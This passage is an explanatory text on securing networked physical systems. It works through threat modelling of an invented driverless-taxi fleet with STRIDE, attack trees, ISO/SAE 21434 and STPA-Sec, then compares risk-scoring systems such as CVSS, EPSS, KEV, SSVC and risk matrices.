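Waterfall Security Solutions counted just 57 cyberattacks with physical consequences worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. In a 2026 report covered by the same article, Dragos says several groups have moved from general reconnaissance to mapping control loops, collecting configuration files and alarm data to learn how to disrupt a process. Dragos says this removes the "last practical barrier" to physical consequences. Waterfall sells one-way gateways and Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks, so both benefit if plant owners worry about attacks.

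The two findings are compatible because one counts past damage and the other describes preparation. But "last practical barrier" is an overstatement, because an attacker with a map of the loop still has to get past the relays, the safety system and the staff.

Waterfall's figure of 57 is probably too low. The smaller Polish heat plant first blamed its outage on a contractor's mistake, and CERT Polska investigated only because it knew of the other attacks that day. Business Today's *Landmark hit* quotes a government source who told The Telegraph that the British generator was far below the size at which the law requires a report. Any total also depends on whether 30 water systems attacked in two days count as one incident or 30. Even several times as many physical incidents would be few compared with the more than 100,000 exposed devices.

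### Segmentation and one-way gateways

Segmentation divides a network into zones and lets only listed connections pass between them. A common design puts a buffer zone between the office and the plant. Office computers can read a copy of the plant's data there, and an engineer working remotely must first log in to an intermediate computer in that zone. Someone who steals an office password must still get past at least one more barrier. In a laboratory test by the consultancy Booz Allen, segmentation slowed AI-driven intruders, but they often found another route, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*.

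The Polish cases show what such designs can miss. Grid operators there require their traffic with a wind farm to cross a serial link that carries only a grid protocol, which makes it harder for an attacker at the farm to reach the operator's own network. But nobody had set rules for the administration page of the cellular router, which had a second connection to the farm's internal network, and the attackers got in that way.

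The main burden of segmentation is labour. Someone has to find every connection, decide which ones the process needs, interrupt production to rewire, and revise the rules whenever equipment changes. MeriTalk's *Compute Demand Raises Stakes for Water Utility Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that small water utilities typically have one to three technical employees, who cover several roles and rely heavily on contractors. Those contractors often want the remote access that segmentation restricts.

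A one-way gateway enforces the rule in hardware. The plant's side has a light source and the office side has a light sensor, with no equipment for sending anything back. Readings can leave the plant, but no command can enter through the gateway, even if an attacker controls the whole office network. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), from NSA, CISA and other agencies, warns about attackers who use AI to write their tools. It recommends one-way gateways, where appropriate, for historians, the databases that store a plant's past readings.

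The gateway also blocks useful incoming messages. The receiver can't request lost data again, so the software has to send extra copies or accept gaps. Engineers can't use it for remote repairs, and software updates must arrive some other way, perhaps on a contractor's laptop, which becomes a route for attackers. An AI model outside the plant could still forecast equipment failures from the exported data, but a person inside would have to make any change it recommended. An unmanned substation or pumping station has nobody to do that, so it needs a channel that carries commands in.

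## How a threat model for a networked machine is built

The owner of an unstaffed pumping station can't close the channel that carries commands in, so engineers have to decide which attacks on it to guard against. They do this with a threat model, a structured account of what they are protecting, who might attack it, and by what routes. The example here is an invented company that runs 500 driverless taxis in one city. Its control room staff can send any taxi a stop command, for example because the taxi's software has a fault or the police have asked.

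### The taxi fleet on paper

The analysts begin with the harms they want to prevent:

- A taxi stops in a dangerous place and another vehicle hits it.
- A taxi keeps driving when it should stop and hits someone.
- Hundreds of taxis stop at once and block the streets, including for ambulances.
- A stranger learns where a passenger went.

The assets are the things an attacker would have to misuse or destroy to cause these harms. They include the stop command, the secret key that authenticates it, the operators' accounts, the command log, and the taxis' positions and camera images.

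Next, the analysts trace the data. A stop command passes through six steps:

1. An operator watching a taxi's camera images clicks "stop" on a console.
2. The console sends the command and the taxi's number to the fleet server.
3. The server checks the operator's account, records the command in a log, adds an authentication code and sends the message over the cellular network to the taxi's telematics unit.
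4. The telematics unit checks the code and the expiry time, then passes the command to the gateway.
5. The gateway passes it to the driving computer.
6. The driving computer orders the brake controller to bring the taxi to a gentle halt in its lane.

The driving computer sends images, position and speed back to the operator. The analysts mark three trust boundaries on this route: where the console's message enters the server, where the cellular signal enters the taxi, and where the gateway lets the command into the driving network.

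They also have to state which attackers they consider. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) lists five profiles for attacks that involve a car's hardware: the owner, a workshop, an unauthorised stranger, an analyst with a spare part, and a remote attacker who already runs code in the car. The taxi company includes remote intruders, dishonest employees, workshop mechanics, and people who buy a telematics unit from a scrapped taxi. The buyer is easy to forget but has unlimited time to study the part, much as the Nissan Leaf researchers studied theirs on a junkyard test bench. If every taxi holds the same secret key, extracting it from one unit exposes all 500 taxis.

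The company leaves out people who cut brake lines, because they don't use a control channel. It also writes down its assumptions, for example that the cellular network may delay or lose messages. If an assumption later proves false, the analysts know which part of the model to redo.

### STRIDE

STRIDE is a method from Microsoft for finding threats, named after the initials of its six categories. Applied to the stop command, it gives this list:

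| Category | Meaning | Threat to the stop command |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Posing as someone else | An intruder logs in with an operator's stolen password and stops a taxi |
| Tampering | Changing data or software | Malware on the console changes the taxi's number, so the wrong taxi stops |
| Repudiation | Denying an action | Operators share one account, so the one who stopped a taxi can deny it |
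| Information disclosure | Reading private data | An eavesdropper learns where a taxi stopped and let its passenger out |
| Denial of service | Making something unavailable | Someone floods the server, and a faulty taxi never gets its stop command |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights one should not have | A support worker who may only view taxis finds a way to stop them |

The last threat resembles the flaw at Kia, where anyone could register as a dealer and take over other people's cars.

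*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, explains the usual procedure for identifying threats. Analysts draw a diagram with four kinds of element: external entities such as users, processes (running software), data stores, and the data flows that connect them. They then check each element for the categories of threat that apply to its kind. For external entities, these are only spoofing (being impersonated) and repudiation (denying an action). Data flows and stores are open to tampering, disclosure and denial of service. Processes are open to all five of these threats and to elevation of privilege.

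The taxi diagram has one user, six processes, two data stores (the accounts and the log) and 13 data flows. Six flows carry the command out, five carry images and readings back, and two connect the server to its stores. The number of combinations to check is

$$1 \times 2 + 6 \times 6 + 2 \times 3 + 13 \times 3 = 83$$

Each combination can produce several concrete threats. Scandariato and colleagues counted an average of 214 possible threats for diagrams with about 14 elements. Analysts shorten the work by grouping similar elements, so they might describe eavesdropping once instead of 13 times.

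### Attack trees

STRIDE produces a list of separate threats, but an attack often needs several steps. An attack tree starts from the attacker's goal and divides it into smaller goals that lead to it. The attacker needs to achieve only one of these at an OR branch, but all of them at an AND branch.

Suppose the goal is to stop 200 taxis at once. The days of work below are invented.

- **OR:** Send the commands from an operator's account
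  - **AND:** steal a password (5 days)
  - **AND:** get past the second login factor (10 days)
- **OR:** Send the commands from the fleet server
  - **AND:** break into the server (60 days)
  - **AND:** gain use of the secret key (30 days)
- **OR:** Cut the taxis off from the server, so that they stop by themselves (20 days)

The attacker adds up the steps of an AND branch and picks the cheapest OR branch:

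$$\min(5 + 10,\; 60 + 30,\; 20) = 15 \text{ days}$$

Now suppose the company buys better login devices, and getting past the second factor takes 55 days instead of 10. The first branch now takes 60 days, up from 15, but the attacker can cut the connection in 20. The new devices therefore add only five days to the whole attack.

The third branch of the tree uses denial of service to stop taxis that should keep moving. It needs no stop command, because the company programmed the taxis to halt when they lose contact. In the STRIDE table, denial of service has the opposite effect of keeping a taxi moving when it should stop.

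A tree contains only the branches that its analysts thought of. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) describes an alternative, in which analysts work upwards from known weaknesses to the harm they might allow. Past attacks help identify those weaknesses. Breier and Hou examined ten published attacks on car hardware and found that seven used a debugging, programming, start-up, diagnostic or update mechanism, while four attacked a cryptographic calculation. The taxi company should therefore add a branch for the workshop's tools before it spends much time on its ciphers.

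### From damage to decision in ISO/SAE 21434

ISO/SAE 21434 is the international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles. Its threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) process combines these methods with a decision about how to handle the risks.

1. **Damage scenario.** The analysts describe a harm, such as a taxi that stops in a traffic lane for no reason and gets hit from behind. They rate its impact on safety, finances, operation and privacy, from negligible to severe. Suppose they rate the safety impact as major, one level below severe.
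2. **Threat scenario.** They describe how someone could misuse an asset to cause the damage. Here, an intruder poses as an operator and sends a stop command. STRIDE is one way to find such scenarios.
3. **Attack path.** They set out the attacker's steps, which in this case are the first branch of the tree.
4. **Attack feasibility.** They rate how easy the path is, from very low to high. If several paths lead to the same threat, they can use the highest rating. Suppose that only the console's login page enforces the second factor, as at Subaru, so they rate the path high.
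5. **Risk value.** They combine impact and feasibility into a number from 1 to 5. In the worked example in *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020), a major safety impact and high feasibility give a 4.
6. **Treatment.** They avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk.

To avoid the risk, the company could remove the remote stop, but it would then have no way to halt a faulty taxi. It could share the risk through insurance, which would pay for a collision without making one less likely. The sensible choice here is to reduce the risk. The company could have the server itself enforce the second factor, and could require a second operator to approve more than five stops in a minute. It would retain whatever risk is left. If it does so on the basis of assumptions, the standard requires it to record the reasons as a "cybersecurity claim", which it may then have to monitor.

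The standard leaves open how to rate feasibility. Two companies can therefore both follow it and reach different risk values for the same path.

### STPA-Sec

Some dangerous commands involve no attacker. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, starts from the control loop and examines when each command would be unsafe. William Young and Leveson extended it to security in 2013 as STPA-Sec. The analysts check each command in four ways:

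| How the command becomes unsafe | Example with the stop command |
|---|---|
| Someone gives it at the wrong moment | An operator stops a taxi inside a smoke-filled tunnel |
| Nobody gives it when needed | A taxi drives into a flooded underpass |
| It comes too early or too late | A taxi stops on a railway crossing |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | A taxi stays locked in place and blocks an ambulance after the fault has cleared |

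Take the railway crossing. An operator sees a taxi 60 metres short of the tracks and sends a stop command. The image took a quarter of a second to arrive, the operator needs 1.5 seconds to react, and the command takes another quarter of a second to reach the taxi. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres a second, with gentle braking at 3 metres per second squared, the taxi travels

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 13.9 \times 2 + \frac{13.9^2}{2 \times 3} \approx 60 \text{ metres}$$

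and comes to rest on the tracks.

Analysts using STRIDE would probably miss this hazard. The operator is genuine and has the right to stop the taxi, nobody altered or read the message, the log recorded it, and it arrived. Under denial of service, the analysts might consider an attacker who delays commands, but here ordinary delay is enough to create the hazard.

The next step is to turn the unsafe command into a rule, such as "a taxi must never complete a remote stop on a railway crossing". *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) did this for 27 unsafe control actions in a fully automated car. To follow the taxi rule, the driving computer has to choose where to stop, which also protects against an intruder who deliberately sends the stop command.

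The analysts then look for causes. *A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS* (2022) applied three methods to one ship system and found 17 unsafe control actions with STPA-Sec. The causes it considers include design errors, software faults and human operators as well as attacks.

Despite this breadth, the method treats security mainly as a threat to safety. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) criticises it for finding only safety-related security goals and giving little guidance on security concepts. An analyst could examine every unsafe stop command and never ask who can see the passengers' destinations, a threat that STRIDE lists as information disclosure.

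### Catalogues of known attacks

Analysts can check their list against what attackers have already done. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, publishes ATT&CK for ICS, a catalogue of techniques used against industrial control systems. The catalogue groups techniques by the attacker's immediate aim, such as getting in, moving between machines or disabling protective equipment. The Triton attackers' attempt to alter a plant's safety controllers is an example of the last. The taxi company can use the catalogue to check whether its tree leaves out a stage that real attacks needed, though some of the techniques apply only to industrial plants.

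EMB3D, also from MITRE, starts from the device. An engineer lists the properties of the taxi's telematics unit, such as accepting software updates over a network. EMB3D then lists the known threats for each property and the protections a manufacturer could build in. The list includes threats that researchers have shown only in demonstrations or in theory. EMB3D can't show what happens when a working telematics unit sends a genuine command at the wrong time, because that depends on the whole system.

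### What UN Regulation 155 requires

The law in many countries requires carmakers to do this kind of analysis. *UN Regulation No. 155* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) makes cybersecurity a condition for approving a new type of vehicle. The manufacturer first needs a certificate, valid for at most three years, for its cybersecurity management system, meaning its procedures for finding and handling risks. These procedures must cover development, production and the years after production ends when the vehicles are still on the road.

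Each vehicle type then needs its own approval. The manufacturer must carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment", protect the vehicle against the risks it finds, and test those protections. The authority checks the documents and also tests a vehicle, concentrating on the high risks. It must refuse approval if the manufacturer skipped the assessment or the tests. After approval, the manufacturer reports at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its protections still work.

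The regulation lists threats that every assessment must consider, including dishonest staff with server access, forged satellite signals, malicious diagnostic messages, stolen update keys and manipulation of remote functions. The list would have directed Kia and Subaru to the right part of their systems, but an entry such as "unauthorized internet access to the server" doesn't identify which web page has the flaw.

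Manufacturers can choose their own method of analysis. The UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* notes that the requirements map closely to ISO/SAE 21434, which is why many manufacturers follow that standard. The regulation's duties fall on the manufacturer. If the taxi company buys its cars and builds its own control room, the manufacturer must consider how the cars interact with outside systems, but the taxi company has no direct duty under the regulation.

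Regulation 155 applies in countries that have adopted it under a 1958 UN agreement on vehicle approval. The European Union has required it for new vehicle types since July 2022 and for all new cars since July 2024, and Japan applies it too. The United States is not part of the agreement. Carmakers there certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, none of which is equivalent to the regulation. China has its own mandatory standard, which began to apply to new models in January 2026.

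### How much analysts miss

Researchers test these methods by giving several teams the same system and comparing their threats with a list prepared by experts. Scandariato and colleagues did this with master's students, who used STRIDE on an online newspaper system. In the first two years of the study, ten teams found an average of 21 valid threats and overlooked 39. The usual measure is recall, the share of the real threats that a team finds:

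$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{threats found}}{\text{threats found} + \text{threats missed}}$$

On average, the teams found 36% of the threats. In a third year, four more teams analysed a version of the system with some security already built in, and they found an average of 31%. Of the threats that teams reported, 19% to 24% were wrong. One team found 53 threats and missed two, while another found eight and missed 52. Teams that spent more hours did not reliably find more.

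These were students analysing a single system, and the experts counted missed threats against a standard STRIDE catalogue, so the exact percentages may not apply to a carmaker. But a larger study had similar results. *Adventures in Threat Modeling* (Mead, 2018) describes tests at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute with more than 250 people, from novices to professionals. They analysed a drone and an aircraft maintenance app with three methods, and no method led teams to report most of the valid threats. Results with STRIDE varied greatly between teams. A method that starts by imagining specific attackers gave more consistent results but covered a narrower range of threats.

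*A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) reports an experiment in which 45 students found fewer repudiation and elevation-of-privilege threats than threats in the other four STRIDE categories. Elevation of privilege applies only to processes, which may explain part of the gap, but repudiation applies to the same kinds of element as spoofing. The gap is worrying for a fleet operator because elevation of privilege is how an outsider gained a Kia dealer's access.

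Where analysts direct their attention also seems to matter. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues compared teams from two automotive companies, 15 practitioners in all. Some teams used ordinary STRIDE, and others used a version that starts with the most important assets. Both approaches found about the same number of threats, but the second found twice as many high-priority ones. An earlier paper on the first company, *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), reports that the ordinary STRIDE team found four high-priority threats, while the other team found the same four and four more. The ordinary STRIDE team therefore missed at least half of the high-priority threats. Each company had only two teams, though, so the difference could come from the people instead of the method.

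Analysts also disagree about which threats matter most. In *Towards a More Systematic Approach to Secure Systems Design and Analysis* (2013), 39 experts ranked the same ten attack routes, and they gave one route every position from first to last. Combining their rankings gave steadier results. People agree much more when they receive a fixed list of threats and detailed scoring rules. With both, raters in *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a study of a payment system for AI agents, chose the same severity band about 92% of the time, though that figure isn't corrected for chance.

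A company could use several teams. If each found 36% of the threats independently, three teams would together find

$$1 - (1 - 0.36)^3 \approx 74\%$$

The real gain would probably be smaller, because teams with the same training tend to overlook the same things.

Practitioners who use these methods reply that an incomplete analysis is still worth doing, because they can fix each threat they find before the product ships. In interviews cited by Mbaka and Tuma, software teams said they valued STRIDE despite the work it takes. Sion, Verreydt and Yskout (2023), in a study for the Dutch national cybersecurity centre, found that practitioners preferred pragmatic techniques to rigorous processes. The practitioners also reported trouble deciding what to include and following up on the results, and identifying a threat improves security only if someone acts on it.

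Opinions like these can't show how much safer a product becomes, but Scandariato and colleagues offer a little direct evidence. In the third year, their four student teams wrote security requirements before and after using STRIDE. Beforehand, every team assumed that the system would somehow know who its users were. Afterwards, they asked for protected passwords, sessions that expire and a way for users to check that they had reached the real system. There was no comparison group, and the teams may have improved partly because it was their second attempt. The improvements are useful even though the analyses missed most of the threats. But Regulation 155 requires an exhaustive risk assessment, which a single team is unlikely to produce on this evidence.

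## How risks are scored and ranked

The taxi company has a long and probably incomplete list of threats. It can't deal with them all at once, so it needs to rank them to decide what to fix first. Most ranking methods consider how easy an attack is and how much harm it would do, but they measure these so differently that the same threat can rank near the top under one method and near the bottom under another.

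### Points for effort

ISO/SAE 21434 lets companies choose how to rate attack feasibility, and an annex gives three example methods. The most detailed is the attack-potential method. Analysts give an attack path points for five kinds of effort, so a higher total means a harder attack. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) and Breier and Hou reproduce the same example values from the standard:

| Factor | Points |
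|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the system | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

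A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

The first of two example threats to the taxi fleet is an intruder using an operator's account to stop a taxi in traffic. The estimate from the attack tree was 15 days of work, which falls under "up to a month" (4 points). Suppose the attacker must also be proficient (3 points) and know how the staff console works, which is restricted information (3 points). The other factors add no points because the login page is always online and an ordinary laptop is enough. The total is 10, which means high feasibility.

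In the second, someone buys a telematics unit from a scrapped taxi, extracts the secret key that all 500 taxis share, and forges stop commands. Suppose this takes an expert (6) up to six months (17). The buyer owns the unit, works from public information and uses standard equipment, so the other factors are zero:

$$17 + 6 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 23$$

This gives low feasibility. The analysts then combine feasibility with impact, using the standard's example matrix:

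| Feasibility | Severe impact | Major impact | Moderate impact | Negligible impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Medium | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Low | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Very low | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The analysts rated the harm from one wrongly stopped taxi as major, so the stolen account gets a 4. The shared key could stop the whole fleet, so suppose they rate its impact as severe, which for safety means life-threatening or fatal injuries. The key still gets a 3, so the company fixes its logins first because the stolen account has the higher score.

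Another team following the same standard could reverse this order. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on self-driving cars' cameras, left elapsed time out of its scores because most of the attacks exploited hardware characteristics. If the taxi analysts did the same, the shared key's total would fall from 23 to 6, which would raise its feasibility to high and its risk value to 5, above the stolen account's.

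### Why feasibility ratings swing

The points for time rise slowly at first and then jump by 13 between one month and six months. The bands for high, medium and low feasibility are also uneven, at 14, 6 and 5 points wide, according to Breier and Hou. A modest change in an assumption can therefore move a threat by one or two bands.

Publishing an attack can cause such a change very quickly. The first person to extract the taxis' key may need six months, but someone who follows published instructions may need only a week (1 point) and proficient skills (3). The total falls from 23 to 4 and the risk value rises to 5, though nothing about the taxis has changed. Anything else that shortens the initial search for a method, including AI tools, has a similar effect.

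Breier and Hou calculate how the feasibility score varies for an attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse to make a chip skip a security check. The first person to carry out the attack scores 27, which is very low feasibility. Someone who repeats it with a spare part scores 11, a mechanic scores 15, and a stranger who would have to remove the part unnoticed scores 21. The same attack can therefore get any of the four feasibility ratings, depending on who carries it out and when. If its impact is major, its risk value ranges from 1 to 4.

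The standard's two simpler methods avoid this swing but create another problem. One looks only at where the attacker has to be, and rates any attack that requires physical access as very low. The other uses a formula from an earlier version of CVSS, a scoring system described below. For an attack that requires physical access, the highest possible result is

$$8.22 \times 0.20 \times 0.77 \times 0.85 \times 0.85 \approx 0.91$$

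and anything up to 1.05 counts as very low. Under both methods the taxis' shared key gets a risk value of 2, whether it sits behind an open test port or inside a tamper-resistant chip.

Breier and Hou propose rating the attacker who repeats a known attack instead of the one who discovers it, and assuming that this attacker has the easiest access available. Smart card certifiers already score discovering an attack separately from repeating it. Breier and Hou would also give a chip no credit for resisting attack until documents or tests support the claim. The proposal would mean more testing for carmakers, so Breier and Hou require test results only where the attack reaches beyond one vehicle or defeats a check that other protections depend on, or where someone has already published a comparable attack.

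### Severity in CVSS

Whereas the attack-potential method rates a path through a whole system, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a single flaw in a product, so that the manufacturer and all its customers can refer to the same number. FIRST, a US-based non-profit that supports security response teams, sets out the current method in *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023).

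Every score starts from 11 base metrics. Five describe what an attack requires:

- where the attacker has to be, from anywhere on a network to touching the device
- whether the attacker has to defeat built-in defences
- whether the attack depends on particular conditions, such as winning a race against another process
- what access rights the attacker needs beforehand
- whether another person has to do something, such as open a file

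The other six metrics record the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, both in the system with the flaw and in other systems. Raters assume the attacker knows everything about the flaw, and they ignore how long an attack takes. The six months of work that made the taxis' key look safe would therefore not affect the CVSS score.

A product's users can then adjust the base score. A threat metric records whether attack code exists or attacks have occurred, and environmental metrics record local conditions, such as an isolated network. If nobody fills these in, the calculation uses worst-case values, including the value for attacks already under way.

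CVSS 4.0 bases its scores on expert judgement. The *cvss v40 user guide* (2023) describes how the developers sorted 15 million combinations of metric values into 270 sets, had experts compare examples from each set, and used the comparisons to rank the sets by severity. To score a flaw, software assigns it a level in each of six groups of metrics. These levels form a code, which CERT/CC's *cvss v4* calls a MacroVector, and the software looks up the code's score in a table. It then subtracts a little if the flaw is milder than the worst case in its set. Scores run from 0 to 10, with 7.0 to 8.9 called high and 9.0 or more called critical.

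Suppose the taxi company's fleet server runs a commercial program with a flaw that lets anyone on the internet take complete control without an account. FIRST treats devices that work only together as one system, so the server and the taxis it controls count as one. The flaw scores high on all three kinds of loss in that system and zero on losses elsewhere, which gives a base score of 9.3.

That score does not account for whether anyone could get hurt. The taxi company can add physical safety through the environmental metrics, by choosing a special value, "Safety", if it can foresee major injuries or deaths. This raises the score by only 0.7, to 10.0, because the flaw was already near the top of the scale. As a result, CVSS scores the flaw almost the same on a server that holds billing records as on one that can stop a taxi on a railway crossing.

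Most people never see the higher, environmental score. NVD, the US government's database of known flaws, does not publish environmental scores because they depend on where each customer uses the product. A manufacturer can add its own safety rating, but this doesn't change the score. FIRST warns that a missing rating doesn't mean a flaw is harmless to people.

### Whether anyone will use the flaw

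A severe flaw may never attract an attacker, so three other systems add information that a CVSS base score leaves out.

| System | Question it answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS | How bad would an attack be? | A score from 0 to 10 |
| EPSS | How likely is an attack in the next 30 days? | A probability |
| KEV catalogue | Has anyone already attacked this flaw? | Listed or not listed |
| SSVC | What should this organisation do? | An action and its urgency |

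The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), also from FIRST, is a machine-learning model that updates its forecasts daily. According to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026), it uses hundreds of variables, but its evidence of real attacks depends partly on decoy systems and on whether anyone has written rules to detect an attack. EPSS probably has less evidence about railway radios and PLCs than about office software, which more people monitor.

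Thirty days is also a short period for industrial equipment. Suppose a flaw has a 2% chance of exploitation each month, and the plant can install the fix only at its yearly shutdown. If the chance stays the same and the months are independent, the chance of exploitation before the repair is

$$1 - 0.98^{12} \approx 22\%$$

CISA has kept its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue since 3 November 2021. It usually adds a flaw only if there is credible evidence that someone has exploited it, and US federal civilian agencies must then fix the flaw by a set date. This means the catalogue can't be used to anticipate a first attack. For example, the unauthenticated brake command on American trains would not have qualified when CISA disclosed it, because CISA knew of no attack that had used it.

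Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a decision tree, as *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) explains. For the fleet server, the company would ask whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they can reach the server from the internet, whether they can automate the attack, and how much harm it could do. If the first three answers are yes and people could die, the tree's recommendation is to act immediately. A flaw in an isolated test computer might wait for routine maintenance.

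SSVC also addresses physical harm more directly than a CVSS base score does. CERT/CC's *Safety Impact* defines a catastrophic outcome as any of several events, including multiple deaths and the total loss of the physical system that the software is part of. Users have to assess the safety impact themselves, so a company that uses the software to run taxis can reasonably reach a different decision about the same flaw than one that uses it to count parking tickets.

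EPSS and the KEV catalogue cover only flaws with a CVE number, the public identifier for a known flaw in a product. A mistake in a company's own website, like the one that exposed Kia's cars, normally has no CVE number. The company therefore has no EPSS forecast or KEV entry for many attacks on fleet servers.

### How well the scores predict attacks

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and Microsoft's own exploitability index on 600 flaws in Microsoft products. Only five appeared in every system's top 100, according to *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026). The systems assess different things, so some disagreement is expected, but a company that fixed the top 100 flaws would fix a very different set depending on which system it used.

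In the same comparison, fewer than 20% of flaws in CISA's catalogue had ever had an EPSS score above 0.5 before CISA listed them. Only 8.3% had scored above 0.9, and 22.4% had no earlier score. *FORGE* (2026) cites two other analyses that found a similar pattern.

These figures could occur even if the forecasts are accurate. Suppose forecasts correctly give 10,000 flaws a 1% chance of exploitation each and 100 flaws a 60% chance each. On average, attackers will exploit 100 of the first group and 60 of the second, so about 63% of the exploited flaws will have had a score of 0.01. Attackers were probably exploiting some of the flaws without scores before anyone had published them, and no public forecast could have covered those.

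The figures do show that an owner who waits for a high EPSS score will often be too late. They may even overstate how well EPSS performs. *Ties at the Top* (2026) points out that the listing date does not show when exploitation began. Some scores that seemed to come before an attack may therefore have come after it.

Combining the systems helps but still misses many flaws. *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* describes a test of this approach on 28,377 flaws. The test first selected flaws that were in the KEV catalogue or above an EPSS threshold, then filtered them by CVSS score. With the EPSS threshold at 0.088, it caught 48.89% of the flaws it was meant to find. A lower threshold would catch more but give staff more flaws to fix.

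There is much less evidence on cars and industrial controllers, so a low score does little to show that a rare controller is safe. For a company that runs physical machines, these scores are most useful for deciding which flaws in its ordinary computers to fix first.

### Security levels for plants

Plant designers have to choose protections before anyone has found a flaw to score. IEC 62443, the main series of international standards for securing industrial control systems, defines four security levels according to the attacker that each part of a plant should withstand. Level 1 covers accidental or casual misuse. Level 2 covers deliberate attacks with simple tools, few resources and general skills. Level 3 covers attackers with sophisticated tools, moderate resources and knowledge of industrial systems. Level 4 covers attackers with similar tools and knowledge but extensive resources and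 strong motivation.

The owner divides the plant into zones and sets a target security level for each. Suppliers state what level their products can support, and the owner then checks what level the installed system achieves. The achieved level can be lower than the supported level, for example when a contractor leaves a PLC's strong authentication switched off.

The standard also divides its requirements into seven groups, including authentication, restricted data flow and availability. A zone can have a different level in each group. For authentication, the standard requires a separate identity for each user at level 2 and above, and a second login factor over untrusted networks at level 3 and above. The remote-access gateways at the Polish wind and solar farms accepted a password alone, so they would have failed level 3 for authentication.

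These levels give an engineer a list of things to build, which a risk value of 4 does not. But the owner has to guess how skilled and motivated an attacker will be, and the likely harm matters only through the owner's choice of target level. The attackers who locked water utilities out of their PLCs in July 2026 needed little sophistication, so a small utility can be at risk even if it reasonably assumes that no well-funded attacker cares about it.

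### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

Risk matrices like the one used for the taxis are common in many fields besides computer security. Cox (2008) examined their mathematics in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that they can rank risks in the wrong order.

Suppose a matrix has a band edge at a probability of 0.10 and puts losses of 60 and 100 in the same band. One threat has a probability of 0.09 and a loss of 100. Another has a probability of 0.11 and a loss of 60. The matrix ranks the second threat higher because it is in a higher probability band. But the expected losses are

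$$0.09 \times 100 = 9 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.11 \times 60 = 6.6$$

so the first threat is the larger risk.

Risk matrices can also give very different risks the same rating. Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. In the attack-potential method, attack paths with 0 and 13 points are both rated high feasibility, but a path with 14 points is in the next lower band.

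A matrix can do worse than chance when more probable events cause smaller losses, as noted in Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's argument. The example can be extended with two more threats, one with a probability of 0.08 and a loss of 120, the other with a probability of 0.12 and a loss of 50. If all four losses are in one band, the matrix ranks the two threats with probabilities above 0.10 ahead of the two below it. The higher-ranked threats have expected losses of 6.6 and 6, while the lower-ranked ones have expected losses of 9 and 9.6. The matrix gets all four comparisons across the band edge wrong, while random guessing would get about half of them right.

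This pattern is common in physical systems, where minor faults happen every week and disasters are rare. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) gives another example of reversed ranking, using two fuel-leak hazards and a US military standard. It proposes replacing the matrix with attack trees that contain actual quantities.

Julian Talbot, who writes about risk management, replies that Cox advises caution but does not tell people to abandon matrices. He also criticises Cox's example because it defines consequences poorly and doesn't describe the likelihood bands. Clearer definitions would help analysts choose the same band, but they wouldn't prevent the reversal above, which can happen at any band edge.

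A more practical defence is that a matrix only needs to sort threats roughly. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* describes it as a screening tool for deciding which issues need treatment first. Expected loss also requires a probability, and nobody can reliably tell a 9% chance of a deliberate attack from an 11% chance. If the true probability of each threat in the first example could be anywhere from 5% to 20%, their expected losses would range from 5 to 20 and from 3 to 12. Because these ranges overlap, expected loss would not settle their order either.

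The taxi company can therefore use a matrix to separate a stolen operator account from a minor leak of maintenance records. But the matrix is a poor basis for ranking a risk scored 3 against one scored 4, especially when changing one assumption would swap their scores. Analysts should compare such close cases directly and record what each rating depends on.

### One fault in 10,000 machines

A risk matrix has no rule for adding risks together, so analysts can't use it to tell whether 1,000 low risks amount to a high one. This matters for fleets because many machines can share a single fault.

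Suppose the taxi company grows to 10,000 taxis, and each has a one in 1,000 chance per year of a fault that disables it. In the first case, the faults come from worn parts and are independent. In the second, all the taxis share a secret key, and there is a one in 1,000 chance per year that someone uses it to disable them all. If each disabled taxi costs one unit, the average yearly loss is the same in both cases:

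$$10{,}000 \times 0.001 = 10$$

The spread around that average is very different. The standard deviation, a measure of how much the loss varies from year to year, is

$$\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.001 \times 0.999} \approx 3.2$$

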